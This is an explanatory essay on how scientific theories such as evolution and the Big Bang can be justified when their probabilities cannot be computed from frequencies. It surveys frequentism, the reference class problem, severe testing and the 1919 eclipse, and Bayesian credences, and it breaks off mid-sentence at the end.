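# How scientific theories are justified when their probabilities cannot be computed from frequencies

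## Why a theory may have no frequency to compute

Scientists are nearly certain of some theories, although nobody can say how often theories of that kind turn out to be true. Philosophers of science have not settled what justifies this confidence. Part of the problem concerns evidence, and part concerns the word "probability", which has several senses. These senses roughly agree for dice and car accidents, but they differ for something that happened only once.

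Three well-established theories show the difficulty. The theory of evolution holds that living species descend from common ancestors, and that populations change over many generations through inherited variation, natural selection and other processes such as random drift. The theory of endosymbiosis holds that mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. It also holds that chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, have a similar origin. The Big Bang theory holds that the observable universe expanded and cooled from a very hot, dense state about 13.8 billion years ago.

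An insurer can estimate the probability that a driver will have an accident next year by counting accidents in the records of a few hundred thousand drivers. Nobody can count how many universes began hot and dense, or on how many planets evolution occurred, because we can observe only one universe and know of only one planet with life. Even a survey of a thousand inhabited planets would mostly show how often life evolves, whereas biologists claim that the species on this planet share ancestors.

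The American philosopher Charles Peirce argued in *The Probability of Induction* (1878) that a person could speak of the probability of one arrangement of nature rather than another only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries", so that someone could put a quantity of them in a bag, shake it, draw a sample and see what proportion had each arrangement. He added that even this would not be enough, because a larger universe would then contain the bag and the person drawing from it, and nobody could give a probability for that universe's arrangement. In the manuscript of a 1903 lecture, *MS 473-474*, he again denied that the theory of chances gives an inductive conclusion any determinate probability, unless the reasoner adds an assumption that turns the inference into a deduction.

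Peirce's remark is decisive for someone who agrees with him that a probability is a proportion. Not everyone does.

### What people mean by a probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the main candidates. Four of them matter most for theories:

- For a frequentist, a probability is a relative frequency, the share of cases of some kind in which a thing happens.
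- On the propensity view, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up, such as a coin together with the way someone tosses it, to produce a certain outcome, or to produce it with a certain frequency over many repetitions.
- A logical probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is meant to extend the idea of logical implication to evidence that falls short of proof, and to hold whatever anyone happens to believe.
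- A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

A frequentist can decline to give the Big Bang a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard von Mises, one of the founders of the modern frequency theory, held that even "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, however much a doctor knows about that person's health.

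The alternative is to imagine the missing cases. Alan Hájek's *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* describes this view, on which the probability of an attribute A in a class B is the value that the relative frequency of A would approach if there were an infinite sequence of Bs. This lets a frequentist talk about the probabilities of universes, but any finite run of observations is compatible with any limit. Even a million tosses of a coin place no strict constraint on the limiting frequency of heads, and we have observed only one universe. It is also doubtful that there is any fact about what an endless series of further universes would have been like, since nobody has said what process would produce them.

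Physicists ascribe propensities, or tendencies, to single things such as one radium atom, so propensities look more promising. But they run from causes to effects. A sick patient may have some propensity to test positive, but it makes little sense to speak of a positive test's propensity to have come from a sick patient. Philosophers call this Humphreys' paradox, and it also applies to theories about the past. A hot early universe may have had a tendency to leave certain effects behind, but cosmologists and evolutionary biologists need to reason from present effects back to past causes, and propensities don't run in that direction.

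### One driver, several accident rates

Frequentism has trouble even with insurance. Suppose that Maria is 23, works night shifts and lives in a village. In her insurer's records, 10% of drivers under 25 have an accident in a given year, compared with 6% of night-shift workers and 3% of village drivers. (The figures are invented.) All three rates are correct, but Maria belongs to all three groups, so the rates alone don't determine her probability of an accident.

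A reference class is a group of similar cases, and its base rate is the share of those cases with the feature in question. The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing among the classes to which a single case belongs. Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps when one class lies inside another, but the young and the villagers only overlap. The insurer could look at young villagers who work night shifts, but Maria may be the only one, and her next year has not happened yet. If the insurer insists on people exactly like her, it has no completed cases to count. It can relax that requirement in many ways, each of which gives its own rate.

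*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a sharper case from the literature on legal evidence. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, is at a rodeo where 99% of those attending did not pay. Among the former Boy Scouts there, the figure is 10%, and among the Canadians it is 33%. Depending on which class is used, Alfred either almost certainly did not pay or probably did.

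Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is circular to define the right reference class as the one that accounts for everything relevant, because without appealing to probabilities, it is unclear which facts about a person are relevant.

### Why the other interpretations do not escape

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a fatal objection to frequentism in particular. Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face their own variants of the problem. In his view, the versions that avoid it fail to explain why probability should guide inference and action.

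The classical interpretation of probability, which is the oldest, divides probability equally among the possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that a cube's sides are half a foot or less. If we divide probability equally over side length, the answer is 1/2. But the faces of these same cubes have an area of at most 1/4 of a square foot, so dividing probability equally over face area gives 1/4, and dividing it over volume gives 1/8. The same cubes get three probabilities because they can be described in three ways, much as one person can have several accident rates.

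Logical probability depends on description as well. Rudolf Carnap, who worked out the most systematic version, derived a formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones. If there are k possible kinds, and s_j of the first s cases were of kind j, the support for the next case being of kind j is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly the reasoner learns. Suppose that there are three possible colours and the first ten balls are all red. With λ = 3 the probability that the next is red is 11/13, about 85%. With λ = 30 it is 20/40, or 50%. Logic does not say which λ to use.

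In Carnap's system, no finite amount of evidence can support a universal statement about an infinite universe, so many proposed laws of nature could never gain any support. A hypothesis's degree of support also depends on the language used to state it, and, as Imre Lakatos objected, new theories often bring new vocabulary. Support can therefore change just because scientists have added a term, which makes it a poor guide to whether a theory is true.

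A propensity belongs to a type of set-up, but a single coin toss belongs to many types, such as a toss of this coin, a toss of this coin by this hand, or a toss at this speed and height. The propensity we assign to the toss can therefore depend on which type we choose. A subjectivist who wants credences to follow known frequencies must also choose which frequencies to use, which is the same problem as in Maria's case.

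A subjectivist who asks only that a person's credences be consistent with one another needs no reference class. But then someone with a credence of 0.99 in common ancestry and someone with a credence of 0.01 may both be beyond criticism, and it is hard to see why either number should guide anyone's beliefs or actions. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories of probability. The label seems right for accounts that require only consistency, but most subjectivists add further requirements.

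Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. There is one probability of an accident given that the driver is under 25 and another given that she lives in a village, but no unconditional probability about which they could conflict. This removes the contradiction but does not tell the insurer which number to use for Maria's premium, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors read probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan argues that the hard part for the doctor is deciding which objective considerations should determine the number, and that calling it a credence does not settle this.

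### What a large number of predictions can repair

An insurer makes predictions for many people besides Maria. Roth and Tolbert show that someone who makes many predictions at once can remove much of the arbitrariness.

Suppose that two statistical models each assign every driver a probability of an accident, and that in every class of drivers anyone has thought to examine, each model's average prediction is close to the observed accident rate. Suppose also that the models differ by more than some small amount ε for a sizeable share of drivers. These drivers can be split into those for whom the first model gives the higher probability and those for whom the second does. At least one of the two groups must be reasonably large, and it can serve as a reference class for testing the models. Within it, their average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the actual accident rate is, at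 least one model misses it by more than ε/2.

The insurer then corrects the failing model on that group, which lowers its squared error (the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes), and repeats the comparison. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop, and by then the models give nearly the same predictions for almost everyone. In one example, Roth and Tolbert start from models with a squared error of at most 0.1 and ask for agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and about 34,000 data points, which is modest for a large insurer or hospital system.

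So two equally well-supported models cannot go on disagreeing widely about a whole population. This result is strong, but Maria may still be among the 5% on whom the models differ. Roth and Tolbert say that scale "does not (and cannot)" eliminate the problem for an individual.

A unique theory is in a weaker position than Maria. The repair averages outcomes over groups, so it needs many cases from the same source whose outcomes somebody has checked. Cosmologists who disagree about the early universe can't check thousands of other universes to find out which of them is wrong. People also disagree about which cases would belong in a proposed class, such as past scientific theories or, for a claim about advanced AI, past technologies.

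### How evidence changes the odds

None of this makes evidence about a theory unmeasurable. To see which part of the reasoning frequencies can support, it helps to write out Bayes' theorem, a consequence of the ordinary rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it runs

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the upright bar means "given". The same formula holds for the claim that H is false. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

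P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds on the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a physicist is looking for a faint source of radiation and starts with odds of 1:9 that it exists, a probability of 10%. Her detector registers a signal. She knows from test runs that such a signal appears 4% of the time with nothing in front of the detector, because of noise, and 80% of the time with a comparable source in place. The likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20, so the posterior odds are 20:9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

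The 4% in this example is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, here that there is no source. It is easily mistaken for the probability that there is no source, which after the signal is 9/29, or about 31%. With prior odds of 1:999, the same signal would make the probability of a source only about 2%. The test runs determine the likelihoods but not the prior odds.

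Peirce's work contains an example of the distinction. Someone draws four balls from an urn in which one ball in three is white, putting each back before drawing the next. The sample will contain exactly one white ball in 32 cases out of 81, and exactly two in 24 cases out of 81. These frequencies measure how often an urn of this kind yields such a sample, and anyone can calculate them or check them by drawing. But someone who has drawn one white ball in four from an unfamiliar urn wants to know how probable it is that the urn is of this kind, and to calculate that, they would need to know how common such urns are.

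Scientists are often in the position of the person with the unfamiliar urn. Geneticists can count how often copying errors arise in DNA, and from this work out how probable a given pattern of shared differences would be if two species had a common ancestor, and how probable if they did not. Astronomers can measure how often a receiver produces a spurious signal. These events happen many times, so the probability of the evidence can be estimated from frequencies even when the theory has no frequency of its own. But mutation counts give a likelihood only for a specific alternative to the theory, because "no common ancestor" covers many possible histories, and the evidence may be improbable on one and quite probable on another.

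Separate pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Two clues with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 400, provided that under each hypothesis the presence of one clue doesn't change the probability of the other. Peirce showed what goes wrong when this condition isn't met. Suppose someone draws beans from a bag to guess the colour of a bean hidden under a thimble. Twenty black beans in a row are good grounds for guessing black. If the person keeps drawing until the count is 1,010 black and 990 white, black again leads by twenty, but the odds that the hidden bean is black are back to about even. Treating every bean as an independent argument for its own colour would give the same confidence in both cases. The beans aren't independent arguments because they all bear on the hidden bean through the mixture in the bag.

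We still need the prior odds, and we cannot get them from ignorance. Peirce asked what someone who knows nothing about Saturn's inhabitants should think about their hair colour. If complete ignorance means a probability of one half, then the probability that their hair matches any given patch on a colour chart is one half, and so is the probability that it matches the patch beside it. The probability that it matches either patch is also one half by the same rule, but adding the two probabilities gives one.

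Peirce concluded that it was a mistake to demand a probability. He held that people who generalize from a sample never know how probable their conclusion is, but they can know how trustworthy their method is, meaning how often a sample taken that way would lead them far from the truth.

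## The view that theories are tested, not given probabilities

Peirce thought that people can know how trustworthy a method is without knowing how probable its conclusion is. Several philosophers and statisticians have since built accounts of science on that idea. On these accounts, a cosmologist assessing the Big Bang theory needs to know how it has been tested and whether those tests would have shown it to be false if it were, but she doesn't need to know its probability.

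### Popper's case against probable theories

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that, as a matter of logic, observations can refute a general theory but never verify it. For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Popper advised scientists to propose bold theories and try hard to refute them, and he called a theory corroborated once it had survived serious attempts.

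He also denied that scientists should aim for probable theories. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies. "The Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds" (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) implies "the Sun bends passing starlight", so the first claim is at most as probable as the second, although it is more informative and easier to refute. Someone who cared only about probability would say as little as possible. So scientists want more from a theory than probability, but once somebody has proposed an informative theory, we may still want to know how probable it is.

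A better argument concerns where the number would come from. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani defends critical rationalism, a present-day version of Popper's philosophy. He criticizes, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in two chance that within a century people will develop AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. Masrani imagines another expert who answers 0.00001%. If neither has counted or simulated anything, we learn only how confident each of them feels. We could learn something from their arguments, because other people can check those for mistakes. Masrani works on Bayesian statistics himself, and he objects only to numbers that no data constrain.

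Tests seem to avoid this difficulty. Two physicists who disagree about how plausible a theory is can still agree about how often a detector gives false signals, because either of them can run it and count them.

### Error rates and severity

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out a theory of such tests in the 1930s. Suppose officials want to know whether the average blood lead concentration of a town's residents is above 12 units. They measure 100 people. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 2, so the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.2, which is its typical variation from sample to sample. The officials decide to reject the hypothesis that the town's average is 12 or less if their sample average exceeds 12.4.

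If the true average is exactly 12, officials who follow this rule will reject a true hypothesis about 2.5% of the time, which statisticians call a type I error. If the true average is 12.2, they will miss the excess about 83% of the time, a type II error. Both figures are error rates for the rule, not the probability that the hypothesis is true once the officials have seen their sample. Neyman recommended following such a rule because people who do so will rarely go wrong in the long run.

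The fact that a rule of inference is seldom mistaken seems a poor reason for believing any particular conclusion drawn with it. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, discuss a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. On Neyman's reasoning, we may infer that she knows the material because people who always draw this inference from such scores will seldom be mistaken. Mayo and Spanos think we may infer it because her score is evidence that she knows the material, since a student who didn't would almost certainly have done worse.

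They turn this into a definition. Write x₀ for the data that a test T has produced. A hypothesis H has come through T severely tested when two conditions hold:

- (S-1) H fits x₀.
- (S-2) Had H been false, T would very probably have yielded data that fit H less well.

In plain words, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown it to be false, had it been false. The degree of severity, SEV(T, x₀, H), depends on the test, the data and the claim together. Take the claim that a true average μ is no greater than some value μ₁, when the sample average is x̄₀. Its severity is

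SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = P(X̄ > x̄₀; μ = μ₁)

The right-hand side is the probability of getting a sample average higher than x̄₀, calculated as if the true average were μ₁.

Suppose the officials' sample average is 12.3. They don't reject the hypothesis, and one of them concludes that any excess over 12 is at most 0.1. If the true average were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time, so this claim has a severity of 0.16 and the data barely support it. The data strongly support the claim that the true average is at most 13, which has a severity above 0.999.

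Severity, or how well a claim has been tested, does not behave like a probability. A claim and its denial can both be poorly tested, but their probabilities must add up to 1. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, treats finding well-tested claims and finding highly probable claims as different goals. Her measure needs a threshold for what counts as severe enough. According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, severity does not converge as samples grow unless that threshold depends on the sample size.

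### The eclipse of 1919

General relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, predicts that light grazing the Sun's edge bends by 1.75 arcseconds. If light responds to gravity but spacetime isn't curved, the bending is half that, about 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers called the Newtonian value. If gravity has no effect on light, there is no bending. Einstein's theory had no adjustable quantity he could have used to change the prediction later.

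Stars that appear close to the Sun in the sky are visible only during a total eclipse. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed an eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa. They compared the stars' positions with those in night photographs of the same part of the sky. *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) gives the results from the two telescopes that the astronomers relied on. The last three columns show how many standard errors separate each result from each prediction.

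| Telescope | Measured deflection (arcseconds) | From 1.75 | From 0.87 | From 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.28 | 6.17 | 11.0 |
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.64 | 3.58 |

If the true deflection were 0.87 and the errors followed a bell curve, a result as high as Principe's would occur about 5% of the time, and one as high as Sobral's less than once in a billion. The eclipse measurements were therefore a severe test of the claim that the deflection exceeds the Newtonian value. They were a much less severe test of the exact figure of 1.75, since a theory that predicted 1.9 would also have passed. According to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019), the most anyone could conclude was that the measurements ruled out both zero and the Newtonian value, and that general relativity might be correct.

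The one-in-a-billion figure also takes a good deal for granted. General relativity alone implies nothing about marks on a photographic plate. If T is the theory and A is the set of auxiliary assumptions, then T and A together imply an observation O. If O fails to appear, it follows only that T or something in A is false. For the eclipse, A included the following:

- The astronomers could separate bending from a change in the telescope's magnification. Both can shift the stars outwards, but a change of scale shifts the stars furthest from the Sun most, while bending shifts the nearest stars most.
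- They had allowed correctly for refraction in the Earth's atmosphere and for the Earth's motion, both of which shift the apparent positions of stars.
- The apparatus itself did not produce the shift. Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe team, had to use comparison photographs from Oxford, so he photographed a different group of stars at both places as a check.
- Nothing else near the Sun bent the light appreciably.

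The assumption about magnification mattered most for a third telescope, at Sobral, which lost focus during the eclipse. Its plates, which the astronomers set aside, gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, when they worked out the change of scale from the plates themselves. The deflection came to 1.52 arcseconds when they assumed that the scale had changed only by the small amount they could calculate.

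In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had no good reason to drop these plates and keep the ones from Principe, and they accused Eddington of bias. If the astronomers had dropped data simply for disagreeing with Einstein, his prediction could hardly have failed, and the test would not have been severe. But the charge of bias looks weak. In *Not Only Because of Theory*, Kennefick (2007) uses letters and worksheets to argue that the decision was Frank Dyson's. Dyson was the Astronomer Royal, he doubted general relativity, and his staff analysed the Sobral plates without Eddington. The observers in Brazil had also noticed the bad focus before anyone measured the plates. When astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured those plates with modern equipment in 1978, they got 1.55 ± 0.34. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody calculate that even with all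 three telescopes included, every standard weighting gives a value slightly above Einstein's.

Popper admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory because Einstein had taken a risk. Popper wrote that if the deflection were "definitely absent", the observation would simply refute the theory. But the telescopes of 1919 could not have shown that it was definitely absent. Mayo points out in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018) that they might easily have missed so small a deflection even if it was there. A blank result would therefore have been poor evidence against Einstein, which shows that a test can be good at supporting a theory but bad at refuting it.

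### Error rates as frequencies

Error rates are relative frequencies in a series of actual or imagined repetitions, so doubts about frequentism also apply to them. Hájek has published fifteen arguments against each of frequentism's two forms. One form, finite frequentism, equates a probability with the frequency among cases that actually occur. On this view, a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin tossed exactly three times could not be fair.

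Hypothetical frequentism avoids this by imagining an endless series, but the limiting frequency then depends on the order of the cases. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. Because there are infinitely many of each, we can rearrange the same tosses so that two heads come before each tail, and the frequency of heads then approaches 2/3.

A defender of error rates can reply that the rates come from a model of how measurements go wrong, and that counting is only a way to check the model. This seems a good answer for telescopes, because Dyson and his assistant Charles Davidson had measured thousands of astronomical photographs in nearly the same way and could check the model against them.

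Someone still has to decide which repetitions to imagine. Clouds left Eddington with two usable photographs, and at another eclipse he might have had many more. According to Mayo, the statistician George Barnard thought that the imagined repetitions should include only results of similar precision, and that people would deride anyone who reduced the stated error because a repetition might yield more usable photographs. Barnard is surely right, but his rule is a choice of reference class that frequencies don't determine.

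### Popper on Darwinism

In a 1974 autobiographical work, Popper called Darwinism "not a testable scientific theory but a metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework for developing testable theories. He worried that natural selection could not be tested. If "the fittest" means "those that leave the most offspring", then the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

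Popper withdrew the charge in 1978, in *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind*. In passages reproduced by the National Center for Science Education, he counts himself among "the culprits" who had made the theory sound nearly tautological, and offers a "recantation". He now held that biologists could state natural selection in a testable form. For instance, they can predict that birds will eat more of the pale moths than the dark ones on soot-covered trees, and then count the survivors. Popper added that a theory stated this way has exceptions, because selection doesn't explain every feature of living things, but he still thought it valuable as a guide to research.

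Popper regarded common ancestry as well tested, although people sometimes cite his 1974 remark as a dismissal of evolution altogether. In a 1980 letter to *New Scientist*, he wrote that the historical sciences, including the study of life's history, are scientific and that researchers can often test their hypotheses.

The episode suggests that Popper's criterion applies to particular formulations of a theory rather than to whole subjects. The hypothesis of common ancestry is about something that happened once, but it makes predictions about evidence that nobody has examined yet. Biologists can test, for example, whether proteins in different species are more alike than they would be by chance.

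Outright refutation is harder to achieve. Failing to find a predicted fossil doesn't by itself refute a theory, because the fossil may never have formed. Similarly, if nobody had detected the deflection of starlight in 1919, it might still have been there. Severity fits such cases better than Popper's original account because it takes into account how likely a search was to find anything.

### Improbable claims that pass

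The philosopher Colin Howson objected that a severe test can badly mislead us about a claim that was very improbable to begin with. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a patient tests positive, the claim that the patient is ill has passed quite a severe test, because a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. But only about 2% of those who test positive are ill, by the same calculation as for the faint source of radiation.

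Mayo answers that the 1-in-1,000 figure describes a population and is not evidence about this patient. She compares the patient to a student from a town where few school-leavers are ready for university. By Howson's reasoning, the student's excellent test results might be poor evidence that she is ready, just because of where she comes from.

Howson seems to be right about the patient, at least if she was tested in routine screening and her doctor knows nothing else about her. But a theory has no population to supply a figure like the 1 in 1,000, so the objection needs a prior probability from somewhere else.

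In 1919 most astronomers found Newton's theory far more plausible than Einstein's, and Dyson wanted to repeat the observations at the eclipse of 1922 before he considered the matter settled. One can describe his caution as a low prior for general relativity or as a worry about some error that the first expeditions had not tested for, but in either case it made sense to photograph another eclipse.

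### From tested parts to whole theories

In the lead example, "if H were false" means that the average has some other value, and a statistician can calculate what would follow. If general relativity is false, some other account of gravity is true, possibly one that nobody has thought of, so nobody can calculate how probable the eclipse results would be on every such account. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts 2013) examines whether a philosophy that demands low error probabilities can deal with high-level theories at all.

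Mayo replies by separating three questions that people often treat as one: whether starlight shifts by the amount Einstein predicted, whether the Sun's gravity causes the shift, and whether general relativity is adequate as a whole. A severe test of the size of the shift doesn't establish what causes it, let alone whether the whole theory is adequate. Physicists had to test other parts of the theory separately, and they did not clearly measure gravity's effect on the wavelength of light, which Einstein had also predicted, until the 1960s.

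This is a fair description of how physicists work, and it usefully shows which parts of a theory nobody has tested well. But biologists are confident of common ancestry as a whole because of many different kinds of evidence, and the definition of severity includes no rule for combining the results of different tests into an assessment of the whole theory.

### Relying on a theory that has survived

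Popper held that corroboration is only a report on how a theory has performed so far and does not justify relying on the theory in future. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why anyone should then prefer a well-corroborated theory when making predictions. Popper answered that choosing the best-tested theory is the most rational thing we can do, even though it may fail. This answer is hard to accept because Popper also denied that past tests give us any reason to expect success.

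Mayo and Spanos say that a test is good only if we can show that it has low error rates. Unlike Popper, they accept that showing this requires inductive reasoning. On this view, an engineer may rely on what a severe test has established, provided that the instruments and materials keep behaving as they did.

For decisions, Masrani recommends thinking up several options, criticizing each as hard as possible and choosing the one that survives best, or criticizing further if more than one survives. This is often good advice, especially since it encourages people to invent new options, but sometimes a decision is due when two options have survived. And suppose a well-tested theory implies that a dam will hold. Before deciding how much to spend on protecting the town below, the engineers would want to know whether the chance that the theory is wrong is closer to one in ten or one in a million,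 and they can't learn that from a list of the tests it has passed.

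## The Bayesian view that evidence changes degrees of belief

Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who treat a theory's probability as a credence, or degree of belief. They are named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman behind Bayes' theorem. A cosmologist can have a credence in the Big Bang theory without a reference class, a set of similar cases from which to compute a frequency. Bayesians hold that her credences at any one time should obey the rules of probability, and that she should revise them in a fixed way when she learns something.

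### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

The best-known argument that degrees of belief, or credences, should follow the rules of probability is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1. Suppose the claim is that it will rain tomorrow. If she is willing to bet in line with her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. She will then have spent $105 on two tickets that together pay exactly $100 whatever the weather. If her credences added up to 0.95 instead, a bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from her for $95, and she would have to pay out $100.

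Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call credences coherent if nobody can construct one against them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Anyone whose credences break one of the basic rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose credences obey the rules.

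She can decline to bet. She might even profit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, since anyone who bought both tickets from her at the prices she considers fair would give her a sure gain. The argument is stronger as a point about how she values things. She values the pair of tickets at $105 although she can see that it is worth $100, which is a mistake even if she never bets. The argument is less convincing for mathematics, because the rules require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. A logician who is 80% confident of an unproved theorem that happens to be true is therefore incoherent, although her caution is sensible.

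The physicist Richard Cox reached the same rules in 1946 without mentioning bets. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a claim is, and that the plausibility of its denial depends only on that number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. Given some technical conditions, if two correct ways of working out the same plausibility must agree, the numbers must be probabilities or rescaled probabilities. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an informal critical essay, argues that Cox's original theorem does not cover even the roll of a six-sided die, and that the repaired versions usually need unusual assumptions. Cox's assumption that a single number measures plausibility is also open to doubt, because people may have no such number for something they know little about.

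### Changing credences when evidence arrives

Coherence alone allows a person to be 99% confident of almost anything today and 1% confident of it tomorrow. Bayesians therefore add a rule called conditionalization. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

She assigns zero credence to every possibility that E rules out, and multiplies her credences in the remaining ones by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The physicist looking for a faint source of radiation started with a credence of 10%, and by Bayes' theorem her credence given a signal was 69%. Conditionalization requires her to raise her credence to 69% when she sees the signal.

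David Lewis found a betting argument for this rule too. Suppose a geologist thinks it 50% likely that a laboratory will find volcanic ash in a rock sample, and 80% likely that the rock is over 60 million years old if ash is found. But she plans to be only 60% confident of that age once the laboratory reports ash. A bookmaker sells her, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the rock is that old, and promises to refund her if there is no ash. He also sells her, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if there is ash. Both prices are fair by her present credences. If there is no ash, she gets her $80 back and loses the $10. If there is ash, she makes $10 on the second ticket, but the bookmaker buys back the first for $60, which she now considers a fair price, so she loses $20 on it. She loses $10 overall in either case.

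Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can do this only to someone who has settled on her plan in advance. The argument is a reason not to plan to break the rule, but it doesn't show that someone who never had a plan must follow it.

The rule also assumes that people become certain of their evidence. Richard Jeffrey discussed cases in which they don't, such as Ramsey's example of someone who thinks he remembers something but isn't sure. Jeffrey's generalization averages over the possibilities:

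P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

If the physicist only glimpsed the detector and is 90% sure that it registered a signal, her credence in the source should be about 62% instead of 69%.

### Two people and five pieces of evidence

People can follow these rules and still start with very different degrees of belief. Suppose Ruth gives a theory odds of 1:1000 and Omar gives it 1:1. They then learn of five independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false.

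| Pieces of evidence | Ruth's odds | Ruth's credence | Omar's odds | Omar's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1000 | 0.1% | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1:100 | 1.0% | 10:1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 1:10 | 9.1% | 100:1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1:1 | 50% | 1000:1 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 10:1 | 90.9% | 10,000:1 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 100:1 | 99.0% | 100,000:1 | 99.999% |

Bayesians call this the "washing out" of priors. Ruth began almost certain that the theory was false, and she ends up nearly as confident of it as Omar. But the gap between them first widens from 50 percentage points to 90, so reasonable people who share evidence can disagree more for a while. Omar's odds remain 1,000 times Ruth's throughout. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2012) argued in a blog discussion that priors wash out only insofar as credences approach 0 or 1, and that subtracting one credence from another is a poor measure of disagreement. The remaining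 difference would matter to the engineers above the dam, because Ruth thinks there is about one chance in 100 that the theory is wrong, while Omar thinks there is one in 100,000.

These results depend on the five pieces of evidence being independent. Suppose they are five newspaper reports of a single laboratory's measurement. Once Ruth has read the first report, she expects the other four whether or not the theory is true, so each of those four has a likelihood ratio of 1. The five reports together count as one piece of evidence, which leaves Ruth at odds of 1:100 and Omar at 10:1. Ruth is still 99% confident that the theory is false, and Omar is 91% confident that it is true.

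Evidence can also be partly independent. Suppose five laboratories make their own measurements but calibrate their instruments against the same reference sample. If the theory is false, there is a 1% chance that a fault in the sample makes every laboratory report a positive result anyway. The probability that all the results are positive is therefore at least 1% if the theory is false, and at most 100% if it is true. This means the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however many laboratories take part. Even with a thousand laboratories, Ruth's odds would rise no higher than 1:10. A single measurement that doesn't use the reference sample could change her odds more than hundreds that do.

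### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Ruth's and Omar's credences moved closer together because the evidence kept favouring the same theory. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that people can expect this convergence under fairly general conditions. His theorem covers a finite list of hypotheses and a series of independent observations of the same kind. If a person gives the true hypothesis a credence above zero, and no two hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities, her credence in the true one will almost certainly approach 1 as the observations accumulate.

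Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 60% is correct, ten tosses will on average contain two more heads than tails, so the odds typically grow by a factor of 2.25 for every ten tosses. Someone who starts with odds of 1:1000 will typically need about 140 tosses to reach 100:1. More tails than expected can delay this, but by the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads becomes increasingly likely to be close to 60% as the tosses continue.

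Evidence about most theories doesn't come as a series of similar tosses. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a much more general result, for any hypothesis that someone can state in a formal language containing arithmetic and terms for observations. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the findings as they come in. As n grows,

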